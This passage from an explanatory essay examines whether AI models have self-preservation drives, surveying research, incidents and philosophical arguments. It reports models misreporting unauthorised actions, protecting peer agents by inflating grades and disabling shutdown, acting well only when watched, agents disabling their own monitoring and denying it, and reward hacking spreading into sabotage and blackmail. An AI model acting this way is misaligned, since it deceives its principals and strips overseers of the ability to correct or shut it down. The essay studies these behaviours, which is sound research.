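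The researchers reviewed the models' records in all 86 cases and found that the model was using the shortcut to complete its task in 83 of them. In 74 of the 83, it had tried the approved procedure first. In 69, it had already opened a document that set out the rules, so ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain most of the violations. Some models then misreported what they had done, and one described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved." The researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user.

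Some models took the shortcut far more often than others. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. If instrumental reasoning alone determined the outcome, equally capable models should behave alike, so something else must keep some of them from taking the shortcut. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 trials when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

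The models' awareness of being tested probably influenced the results less here than in Anthropic's study. The researchers found clear statements that the situation might be a test in only 11 of the 1,680 records, although a model may notice without writing it down. The tasks were still simplified, with no real users or permanent consequences. Most of the shortcuts protected a service, a budget or a deadline rather than the model, so the study is better evidence about models taking resources than about models trying to survive.

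### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, March 2026) describes behaviour that is harder to explain as a means to an assigned goal. The researchers gave a model the job of grading another AI agent's work or managing the files that contained the agent. If the model did this job properly, the other agent would be shut down or deleted. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together, but it was not told to protect the other agent.

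All eight models tested sometimes tried to protect another AI agent from being shut down. They inflated grades, disabled shutdown settings, copied the other agent to a safe place, or behaved properly only when they expected people to be watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task as unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. The behaviour was weaker, but still present, towards agents with a record of being uncooperative.

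A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models and found the same pattern in most scenarios: models protected trusted colleagues more than others. The size of the effect was less consistent. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it repeated its own tests on that model.

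In some of the replication's trials, the colleague was a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Four models protected the human about as much as the AI, so their behaviour was not specific to AI colleagues. Longer reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 violated its instructions, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned the conflict and then justified the choice.

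Of these results, the protection of colleagues comes closest to meeting the standard for a drive. It appeared without prompting, and Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the instructions did not stress any goal. It interfered with the task, because a model that inflates a grade has failed at grading. It also appeared in six scenarios, but they all took place in one fictional company and concerned one kind of decision, so it only partly meets the second condition. The company shares its name, OpenBrain, with the leading AI developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Alexander co-wrote, and some models may have been continuing a familiar story. Song says that nobody knows the cause. Her team's possible explanations include role-playing, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve colleagues.

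If this is a drive, it is directed at the welfare of others rather than the model's own survival. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in only 1% of trials when it was alone, but in 31% when it knew of a colleague. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that the other agent would "lose its partner" if Flash were shut down. These results partly support Pinker, Zador and LeCun, because the models showed little sign of the animal survival instinct that these critics said machines would lack. But a tendency that nobody had assigned still led the models to interfere with shutdown.

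### Incidents outside the experiments

In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case in which a deployed model had turned against its company as the models in its experiments had. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can misbehave on a large scale against a real target. But the attack grew out of a cybersecurity test, so the agents may have been carrying an assigned task far beyond its limits. If so, it was a serious case of the behaviour Russell predicts, which doesn't require any wish to survive.

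OpenAI reported in *How we monitor internal coding agents* (2026) that it had seen no evidence of motives beyond the assigned task, such as self-preservation, in its own agents. In October of that year, it disclosed that two agents had weakened the systems monitoring them during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation."

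Real incidents are poor tests of motive because investigators can't see how the agent would have acted in different circumstances. In experiments, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made a shortcut useless and the behaviour almost vanished, and the DeepMind researchers could move the shutdown to the end of the task. After an incident, investigators have one set of records and the agent's account, which may be false. One of the two agents in the October cases denied having removed its monitor. OpenAI is now developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. These tests would let it vary the circumstances as the experimenters did.

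## Does such behaviour come from training, human text or instructions?

In experiments, researchers can change how they train a model or what they tell it and compare the results, which they can't do with a real incident. These comparisons help to separate training, human text and instructions as possible sources of self-preserving behaviour.

- Reward training may produce it, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever helps a model finish its tasks. The behaviour should then become more common as reinforcement learning goes on.
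- Human text may produce it, because the text used in pretraining is full of people who want to live and machines that rebel. The behaviour should then resemble those stories, turn up where it doesn't help with the task, and change when developers change the text.
- Instructions may produce it, because a model told to succeed at any cost may only be obeying. The behaviour should then depend on the wording and vanish when the instructions are clear.

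### Following one model through training

In early 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a test of whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover six behaviours: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people, and strategically appearing to share developers' aims. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and has to describe its plans, including any steps people might not notice. A second AI model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested.

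He and colleagues wanted to compare models trained directly on results with models trained on human feedback. Training on results rewards whatever reaches the goal, whereas human raters can mark down an answer that reaches it by bad means. But finished models differ in size and training data too, so a difference between the two groups wouldn't show that reinforcement learning caused it.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its later training. In the reinforcement learning stage of that training, a program checked the model's answers, for example by running its code. The table shows some of the results.

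| Point in training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The rise from 25.0% to 38.2% happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six more answers out of 76, and the two AI judges agreed on just 55% of the answers at that point, so it may be noise. The later fall is clearer, as 13 tasks stopped producing the behaviour between the first version and the last, and only 3 started. A larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

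These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens a drive to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade's researchers had suggested the resistance in their shutdown tests came partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model has little reason to gather resources or protect itself to answer a mathematics or coding problem correctly. Rewards for long projects, where a model gains by getting round obstacles, might have a different effect.

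The study is also limited to one family of models, and its two judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average. It measures what a model writes, so the model may have become less likely to express such plans without becoming less inclined to them. The researchers cut off every answer at about 750 words, which could have hidden some plans if later versions reasoned at greater length.

### When a model learns to cheat

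Reinforcement learning can also encourage behaviour that it never rewards. A model rewarded when its program passes tests can learn to cheat, for example by making the program exit before the tests run. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat this way also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals.

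Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with Llama 3.3, Meta's open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, plus hints about how to cheat. The versions that learned to cheat misbehaved more in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for detecting misbehaviour. The versions that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. When the researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved about as little as versions that had never cheated. Another group's replication found no benefit from this rewording, so it may not work on every model.

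This differs from how a monkey learns to want a tone that comes before juice, because blackmail never came before a reward in this training. The effect of the added sentence suggests that the model was learning what kind of agent cheats. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

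Jose and Stastny also tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, but once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model not trained on the documents. The link between cheating and other wrongdoing was evidently hard to break, and the model most likely learned it from human writing.

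### Drives that evolved in the authors

Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue that machines lack a survival instinct because they didn't evolve. But language models learn from text by people, who did evolve and who wrote about what they wanted. To predict how a story continues, a model has to represent its characters' motives. In an example from Marks and colleagues, which Claude completed before it had any training as an assistant, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David wants the job too, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model can write about ambition without having a career to protect because it learned from text by people who have ambitions.

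A model could also learn the pattern of a survival drive from human text, without having ancestors that struggled to survive. LeCun himself said in 2026 that language models emulate the people who wrote their training text. Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting a primate's psychology onto machines, but pretraining exposes models to a vast record of that psychology.

Representing a character who fears death is different from acting on that fear. Marks and colleagues suggest how one might lead to the other. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model also draws on the AIs described in its training data, and they consider the Terminator and HAL 9000 bad role models.

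In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips." Paperclip-making is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and Claude's training probably didn't reward an interest in it. Zador and LeCun blamed films for giving people a false belief about machines, but machines that learn from the films' stories might make that belief partly true.

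### Changing what models read

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four small models from scratch on web text that differed only in what it said about AI. The added documents about AI included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, divided into two sets. Each scenario offered two actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI to survive, gain resources or avoid correction. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

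| Text about AI | Harmful choices, first set | Harmful choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text or extra bad examples had little preference either way, and the bad examples did not make them strongly favour power. Removing text about AI made harmful choices less common, and adding good examples reduced them much more, even in scenarios the examples did not cover. The benefit lasted through further training in following instructions. After that training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made 34% harmful choices and the one trained on good examples made 9%. But these models only chose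 between written answers, and none of them went through the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a similar view of why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. They considered whether rewards in training had encouraged it, but concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary conversations, so when Claude had to act through software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

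They support this with several experiments. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer acting as its trained character. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo such improvements, as it probably would have if it had caused the problem.

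Anthropic went further in its public statement, saying that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Euronews (2026). The experiments with Claude do not prove this, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for headaches. Tice and colleagues tested the cause more directly by removing text about AI from the training data, though only in small models.

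### Role-play and claims of feeling

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was a test, which is evidence against deliberate play-acting. This does not rule out Marks and colleagues' account, in which the model is continuing a story, because a character in a story also takes the story to be real. A model with access to email can send someone a real threat even if it is only playing a character.

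Training a model to claim that it is conscious can also lead it to express other human attitudes. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and have feelings while still calling itself an AI. The model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, although none of the examples mentioned shutdown. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning. When researchers invited it to contribute to a plan for this monitoring, it sometimes added limits to protect the privacy of AI systems.

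The model did this openly, stayed helpful, and acted on its new preferences only when asked for its own contribution. Two open models changed in the same direction, but less. Telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than the training, which suggests that role-play explains at least part of the change. In both cases, the dislike of shutdown accompanied the claim of consciousness, as it often does in human writing.

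A developer can also train a wish to continue existing directly into a model, although LeCun expected that nobody would build such a drive into a machine. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) did something close to this in *When AI Says It Feels*. They wanted to see what happens when developers stop training models to deny feelings. Using ordinary gaming graphics cards, they applied reinforcement learning to reward five small models for human-like answers to questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" and "Do you fear death?" The models learned to talk about such a wish, which falls well short of acting on it.

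### The wording of the task

Clearer instructions largely removed the resistance in the shutdown tests, so unclear wording explains much of it. Pressure explains much less. In office tasks designed by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, models took more shortcuts when the rules were vague but not when the task sounded urgent, which counts against the idea that they were only obeying a strongly worded demand.

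The wording of the instructions also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. Models given identical instructions behaved very differently, and some in Anthropic's tests tried blackmail even when nobody had given them a goal to protect.

### Goals that nobody set

The evidence best supports human text as a source of motives that resemble a wish to survive. When researchers changed the text, the behaviour changed too. Text can also explain Claude's paperclips and GPT-4.1's sadness about shutdown, which the models were neither rewarded for nor instructed to produce. Unclear instructions better explain cases where a model resists interruption in the middle of a task. There is little evidence so far that reward training creates a wish to survive, but there is good evidence that it can teach models to cheat and that cheating can spread into wider misconduct.

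Training may account for more of this behaviour as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues note that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so reward alone can produce goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a human character. They think much heavier reinforcement learning could add such behaviour to language models, although their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when this training grew substantially. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that cheating on rewards becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the misbehaviour was.

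Zador and LeCun's premise that a machine's goals are the ones people set for it fits instructions best, although people must still spell out the limits of even a clear goal. It fits reward training less well, because developers choose what to reward but did not choose the sabotage that came with cheating. It fits human text worst, because the motives come from millions of people who were not setting goals for a machine. Developers do choose which text to use, though, and Tice and colleagues' good examples reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Careful developers might therefore make the premise true, but it does not hold by default.

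## Can something that is not alive have a stake in surviving?

A language model trained on human text may write about its own shutdown much as a person writes about death. Some biologists, neuroscientists and philosophers deny that this could ever amount to a drive. In their view, a system has something at stake only if it must keep producing and repairing itself to exist. A program doesn't have to do that, so its talk of survival is like an actor's lines. This view goes further than Pinker, Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution, which leaves open whether training could supply a drive to survive. On the biological view, training alone could not, because the machine would also have to depend on producing and repairing itself.

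### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean scientists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) divides the cell's cycle of self-production into three parts.

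1. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules.
2. These molecules fold and assemble into working parts, such as enzymes and the cell membrane, which they can do only in the right chemical conditions.
3. The membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and this keeps the metabolism going.

Each part of the cycle depends on the others, so the cell falls apart if one of them stops for long. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) contrasts the cell with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself.

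In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist now at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, noticed a tension in this cycle, according to Quanta Magazine. A cell must take in matter and energy to produce itself, but it must shut them out to stay distinct from its surroundings. It manages both by adjusting what it lets through as its needs and circumstances change. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Di Paolo works within the *enactive approach*, which traces thinking back to this kind of self-maintenance. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) stress that the approach has extended the original theory and perhaps departed from it. Researchers using it now look for self-maintaining networks at larger scales than the cell.

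Di Paolo's account also depends on *precariousness*, which means that the processes in such a network would run down without one another's support. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) illustrates this with a *glider* from the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid of squares. Each square turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A glider is a group of five "on" squares that re-forms every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. No square belongs to it permanently, and switching on one more square beside it can destroy it. The glider is a toy model, but it shows that a fragile pattern can renew itself inside a computer. Unlike a bacterium, which can swim towards food, a glider can't steer away from danger.

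### What a machine would need in order to care

Di Paolo told Quanta that an AI would need a body before it could care about surviving. The body's parts would have to depend on one another and on the outside world, with no guarantee that they would continue to exist. It wouldn't need a human shape. He imagines a robot that keeps a skill only by using it but may overheat whenever it does. The robot would have to balance its temperature, energy and abilities, and it would need those abilities to restore itself. If someone gave it a task, it might ask to postpone it until the next day.

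A language model is in a different position, because a wrong answer doesn't damage the weights that produced it. A model that gives enough wrong answers may lose its customers, and its developer may then withdraw it, but that depends on other people's decisions. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time would come closer to having a stake, though a copy of it on a disk would still survive a missed payment.

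Jaeger makes this a general argument against artificial agency, writing that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive." He argues that an organism has to work constantly to stay in existence, so it has a goal that nobody gave it. A program does no such work, he says, and people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. He concludes that a program's goals always come from outside, and that larger models won't change this because agency depends on organisation, not size.

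The conclusion is ambiguous. Everything in a model does come from its training, its instructions or its developers' code, but that doesn't mean somebody chose each of its goals. Anthropic's models, for example, began sabotaging safety research after learning to cheat on programming tests. Jaeger would say that a goal that nobody chose still isn't the model's own. That may be right, but people would have to deal with the sabotage either way.

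Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, is more cautious. His *biological naturalism* holds that only living systems can be conscious. He argues that emotions come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which serve to keep the body alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that the need to stay alive "reaches deep into the interior of each cell," and cites evidence that some neurons fire to clear away their own waste. He also points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. By the same reasoning, simulating hunger would not make a computer hungry.

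Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that most researchers don't share his view. He also allows for life that is not based on carbon. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar position, that need and drive belong to the life of the whole organism and that no model computed in the brain could replace them. It also describes the opposing view, that a system could be conscious without maintaining itself, because self-maintenance is a feature of human consciousness and not of consciousness in general.

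### Hinton and Di Paolo

Quanta interviewed Di Paolo and Geoffrey Hinton separately, and its essay contrasts their views. Hinton makes the familiar argument that a capable agent will derive the goal of surviving from the goals people give it. Di Paolo said that a system that truly cared would put its own existence ahead of anyone else's goals. The essay concludes, in its own words rather than his, that self-preservation "can't be a subgoal; it has to be the core goal."

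If the two men are describing different kinds of motive, we should be able to tell them apart by what a machine does.

| Situation | Survival is only a means | Survival is the core goal |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | Resists | Resists |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Accepts | Resists |
| Finishing the task will destroy the machine | Finishes it | Refuses |
| Abandoning the task would let the machine last longer | Keeps working | Abandons it |

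The motives lead to different behaviour in three of the four situations, so the distinction is not just verbal. Hinton's argument supports only the middle column, but his remark that chatbots "want to survive like we do" belongs in the last column. Gemini fitted the middle column when it resisted shutdown during a task but accepted it after handing in its answers.

Quanta wrongly infers that because AI has no will to live, nobody need fear it tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown unless someone tells it to. Di Paolo's account doesn't imply this, because an agent with no stake in surviving could still resist shutdown to finish a job. In that case, the two sides disagree only about whether to call the resistance self-preservation.

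The claim that survival must come first is also too strong for living things. Jaeger notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or relatives. A honeybee worker, for example, usually dies after stinging a mammal in defence of the hive.

### Defence without caring

A chess program moves its king out of danger although it loses nothing if the king falls. Its opponent still has to counter those moves. Similarly, people who need to switch off an agent have to deal with what it does, whatever its motive. Philosophers call this a *functional* reply because it concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of.

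Seth's distinction between intelligence and consciousness supports the reply. He says that consciousness is mostly about being, so a simulation of it may not be real consciousness, whereas intelligence is mostly about doing, so an accurate enough simulation of it may count as real intelligence. He notes that computers do play chess, even without a human understanding of the game. Blocking a shutdown is also something a system does, so his reasons for doubting that a machine could feel afraid don't rule out a machine that acts as if it were. Melanie Mitchell, who thinks that today's systems have no will to survive, told Quanta that they could do catastrophic harm with access to someone's bank account, "even if they're just role-playing."

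Viruses show that something can be dangerous without maintaining itself. A virus has no metabolism and depends on a host cell to make its parts, so it is not autopoietic. People can store a virus in a freezer for years, much as they can store one of Jaeger's algorithms, and the virus can still infect someone afterwards.

Jaeger thinks that a superhuman AI "running free" is extremely unlikely, partly because software needs people or purpose-built hardware to affect the world. That reason is less reassuring now than it was in 2023, because developers have since connected models to email, code and other companies' computers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without bodies. Their attack shows that software can act against people's wishes without being an agent in Jaeger's sense.

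### Would the behaviour be brittle?

Defenders of the biological view can answer that a real stake also affects behaviour. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of animals trapped in a burning building, where automatic breathing no longer helps because the air has changed. An animal that feels itself suffocating can try different actions and notice which make the feeling better or worse. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), present AI lacks this kind of robustness and is brittle in open-ended settings. If so, an AI's imitation of a survival drive should fail in unfamiliar situations. Developers should also be able to remove it easily, because nothing in the system would work to restore it.

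Some evidence fits the view that only living things have a stake in surviving. Gemini stopped resisting shutdown after a clear instruction, whereas an instruction cannot take away a starving mouse's hunger. But this result also fits Hinton's account, in which the model resisted only to finish its job.

Other evidence counts against a close link between stakes and robustness. Chess programs defend their kings in positions that no one has reached before, because they search for a good move instead of repeating a learned one. If developers blocked one way of avoiding shutdown, a planning agent could likewise work out another from its goal, without any stake in survival. Training can also leave behaviour that is hard to remove, as Jose and Stastny found when they failed to break the link between cheating and other misconduct in Llama.

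Even in an animal with a real stake in surviving, a drive is not always hard to remove. Adult mice lose the drive to eat when they lose their AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, although newborn mice compensate for the loss.

Three kinds of experiment would help to settle the question.

- Developers could train an agent to accept shutdown and then train it further on long projects that shutdown would ruin. If the resistance came back, it would not be easy to remove in practice, whatever its source.
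- Researchers could threaten an agent in a way that stories about AI seldom describe, such as slowly corrupting its memory. A model that was only continuing a familiar story would probably not protect itself, while a planner or a system with a real stake might.
- Engineers could give two robots the same job, one with a body that wears out and needs care, and the other with guaranteed power and repairs. The biological view predicts that the first will cope better when conditions change.

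If the vulnerable robot succeeds, that would support the idea that having a stake in surviving makes behaviour robust. Robots without such a stake could still be dangerous, because a brittle system can do a lot of damage before it fails.

### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers want to give machines a stake in surviving. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines with vulnerable bodies that regulate their own condition, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports. They argued that such a machine's condition would matter to it in a way that a goal set from outside does not. A low battery or a damaged sensor could act like hunger or injury, but only if it affected how the machine controlled itself. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes such signals from passive readings. A phone's battery symbol is a passive reading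 if the phone keeps running as before until the battery runs out.

Solms and colleagues have built a simple agent of this kind in a virtual world. To "survive," it has to meet three competing needs, which it can't add into one score. Someone who is dangerously hot and short of oxygen can't make up for the lack of air by cooling down, so an organism has to track each need separately. The agent therefore keeps working out which need is most urgent and how confident it is of meeting it. Solms and colleagues say that, unlike language models, the agent has a stake in its predictions because a wrong prediction about its needs brings it closer to its end.

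Jaeger could object that someone can restart this program too. Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, offer an answer by calling an agent mortal if it can reach a state it can't recover from on its own, even if somebody else could repair it. Similarly, a patient whose heart a doctor restarts still had a great deal to lose. If this answer is right, something need not be biologically alive to have a stake in surviving, but it would need more than an instruction to value its life.

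A stake in surviving may also bring a desire for control. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent will try to increase its *empowerment*, a measure of how many different futures its actions can bring about. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight places has 3 bits of empowerment. If a damaged wheel limits it to two places, it has 1 bit, and if it cannot move, it has none. Empowerment resembles Turner's measure of power, but designers who built a mortal agent would be creating the motive to seek it.

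Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that these agents would learn to care for others, because reliable partners give each other more options. They acknowledge that an agent may instead gain options by restricting other agents, though they think this often backfires in the long run. Their argument is weakest for a machine so capable that it no longer needs human partners. *Functional Emotion Without Character* warns that a self-preserving system can be dangerous, and Seth adds that a conscious machine might have its own interests, which would make it harder to align with human interests.

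A machine with a stake in surviving might be less useful. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention space missions among the jobs that call for machines able to maintain themselves, but Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because it would probably refuse to go to Mars.

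## Can designers leave out harmful drives and add safe ones?

If a robot refused to go to Mars because it valued its own survival, that would be because engineers designed it that way, and they could have designed it differently. Pinker and LeCun both rely on engineers to decide well, since neither thinks that every possible AI would be safe. Pinker advises against building a malevolent, tamper-proof computer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that HAL had an objective without constraints, and that a powerful machine like that will do damaging things. Russell would agree, but they differ over whether designers can and will supply the right constraints.

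### Pinker's self-refuting catastrophe

The *value alignment problem* is the problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. In stories that illustrate it, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and an AI told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips. In his Popular Science extract, Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they depend on two premises he finds absurd.

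1. People are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.
2. The AI is clever enough to rewire brains but so stupid that it misunderstands a simple request.

Pinker disputes the first premise, arguing that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He even quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down," only about building bridges.

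But an AI can do harm even if people don't hand over control to it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the stage at which Pinker expects developers to catch such problems. Tests are also less reliable when a system can recognise them, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes did, whereas a bridge bears a load the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

Pinker objects to the second premise because he sees working out what a speaker means, and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, as part of intelligence. He writes that only in a television comedy would a robot told to "grab the waiter" lift the man over its head. He is probably right that a very capable AI would understand what people meant. But by his own distinction between thinking and wanting, an AI can understand an intention without wanting to fulfil it, just as a swindler understands what the victim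 hopes for. If the dam machine's only goal is the water level, it can know that its owners would be horrified by a flood and still cause one. It also has no conflicting goals to balance unless somebody gives it a second goal, such as keeping the townspeople alive.

Pinker could reply that designers should make doing what people mean the machine's goal, so that a more intelligent machine would serve it better. This is a good reply, and it partly works in language models trained to follow instructions. However, it no longer relies on intelligence to prevent the disaster, because someone has to make sure that the machine has this goal. In most cases where Wiedermann-Möller's office agents took a shortcut, they had already opened the document setting out the rules.

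### Safeguards, updates and police

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun listed several lines of defence.

- Designers put safeguard terms, such as a penalty for hurting people, into the machine's objective.
- They keep a way to add new terms when the machine behaves badly, much as education and law correct people.
- Part of the objective is trainable, so that handlers can teach the machine without reprogramming it.
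- If all this fails, a second machine built solely to neutralise the first will win if it has similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. LeCun compared such machines to police whose jurisdiction covers only AI.

Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, replied that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to release a product before it is safe enough. In the dispute over Facebook's objectives, Russell added that the platform was not very intelligent but extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. The company stopped using clicks, and later time spent in the app, to measure success, but only after each had shaped what billions of people saw.

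LeCun thought that he and Russell might agree that a machine's objectives need updating, since nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective nobody could change. But a machine that plans ahead may resist such changes, like Omohundro's chess robot. Updating is therefore a weak safeguard against the machines that most need it, unless something else makes them accept the changes.

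LeCun also suggested using AI to set the objectives of other AI, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs." A GAN is a pair of networks in which one produces fakes, such as photographs, and the other, the discriminator, tries to spot them. Bengio answered that networks which judge other networks tend to be biased, and that training against a judge that never changes doesn't work because the producer settles on a single kind of output. The experiments on peer preservation also give reason for doubt, because models sometimes protected the agents they were supposed to grade. Those were general-purpose language models, though, and a specialised police machine might do better.

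LeCun remains confident, and Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he called the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, "totally preventable." He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed." Better sandboxes might well have stopped the attack. But in 2019 he argued that people would not be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, and one of the leading developers left gaps in them. His reassurance holds only if engineers use their ability to prevent such failures.

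Yann LeCun often compares AI to aircraft, which became safe through repeated correction. An editor's note in TIME's *Yann LeCun* points out that thousands of passengers died in the process. Trial and error works if people survive the errors and can still correct them, and the two sides dispute whether that would be true of AI. Bengio's 2019 summary of the argument as a disagreement over how likely value alignment is to succeed therefore still holds.

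### A machine built around its objectives

LeCun has since proposed a general design he calls *objective-driven AI*. In the version in his slides (LeCun, 2023), the machine chooses what to do as follows.

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. A world model predicts what would happen, step by step, if the machine took a certain series of actions.
3. A task cost measures how far the predicted result falls short of the goal.
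4. Guardrail costs measure the harm at every predicted step.
5. The machine searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a robot can deliver coffee in two minutes by running through a crowded corridor, where it would knock over a child, or in five minutes by another route. If the penalty is 1 for each minute and 100 for knocking someone over, the corridor totals 102 and the other route totals 5, so the robot takes the longer route. The guardrail has to cover the whole journey. If it covered only the final state, in which the coffee has arrived and the child is back on her feet, the corridor would total only 2 and the robot would take it.

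LeCun told TIME that engineers can hard-wire such a system so that its outputs cannot break the guardrails. A valuable enough task could outweigh the coffee robot's penalty, but not an absolute limit. However, the limit applies only to predicted harm. If the world model fails to predict the collision, or the guardrail doesn't classify a child in a costume as a person, the shorter route has a cost of 2 and the robot takes it. LeCun acknowledged in the same interview that nobody has begun to solve the engineering problem, because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system.

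### Writing the built-in costs

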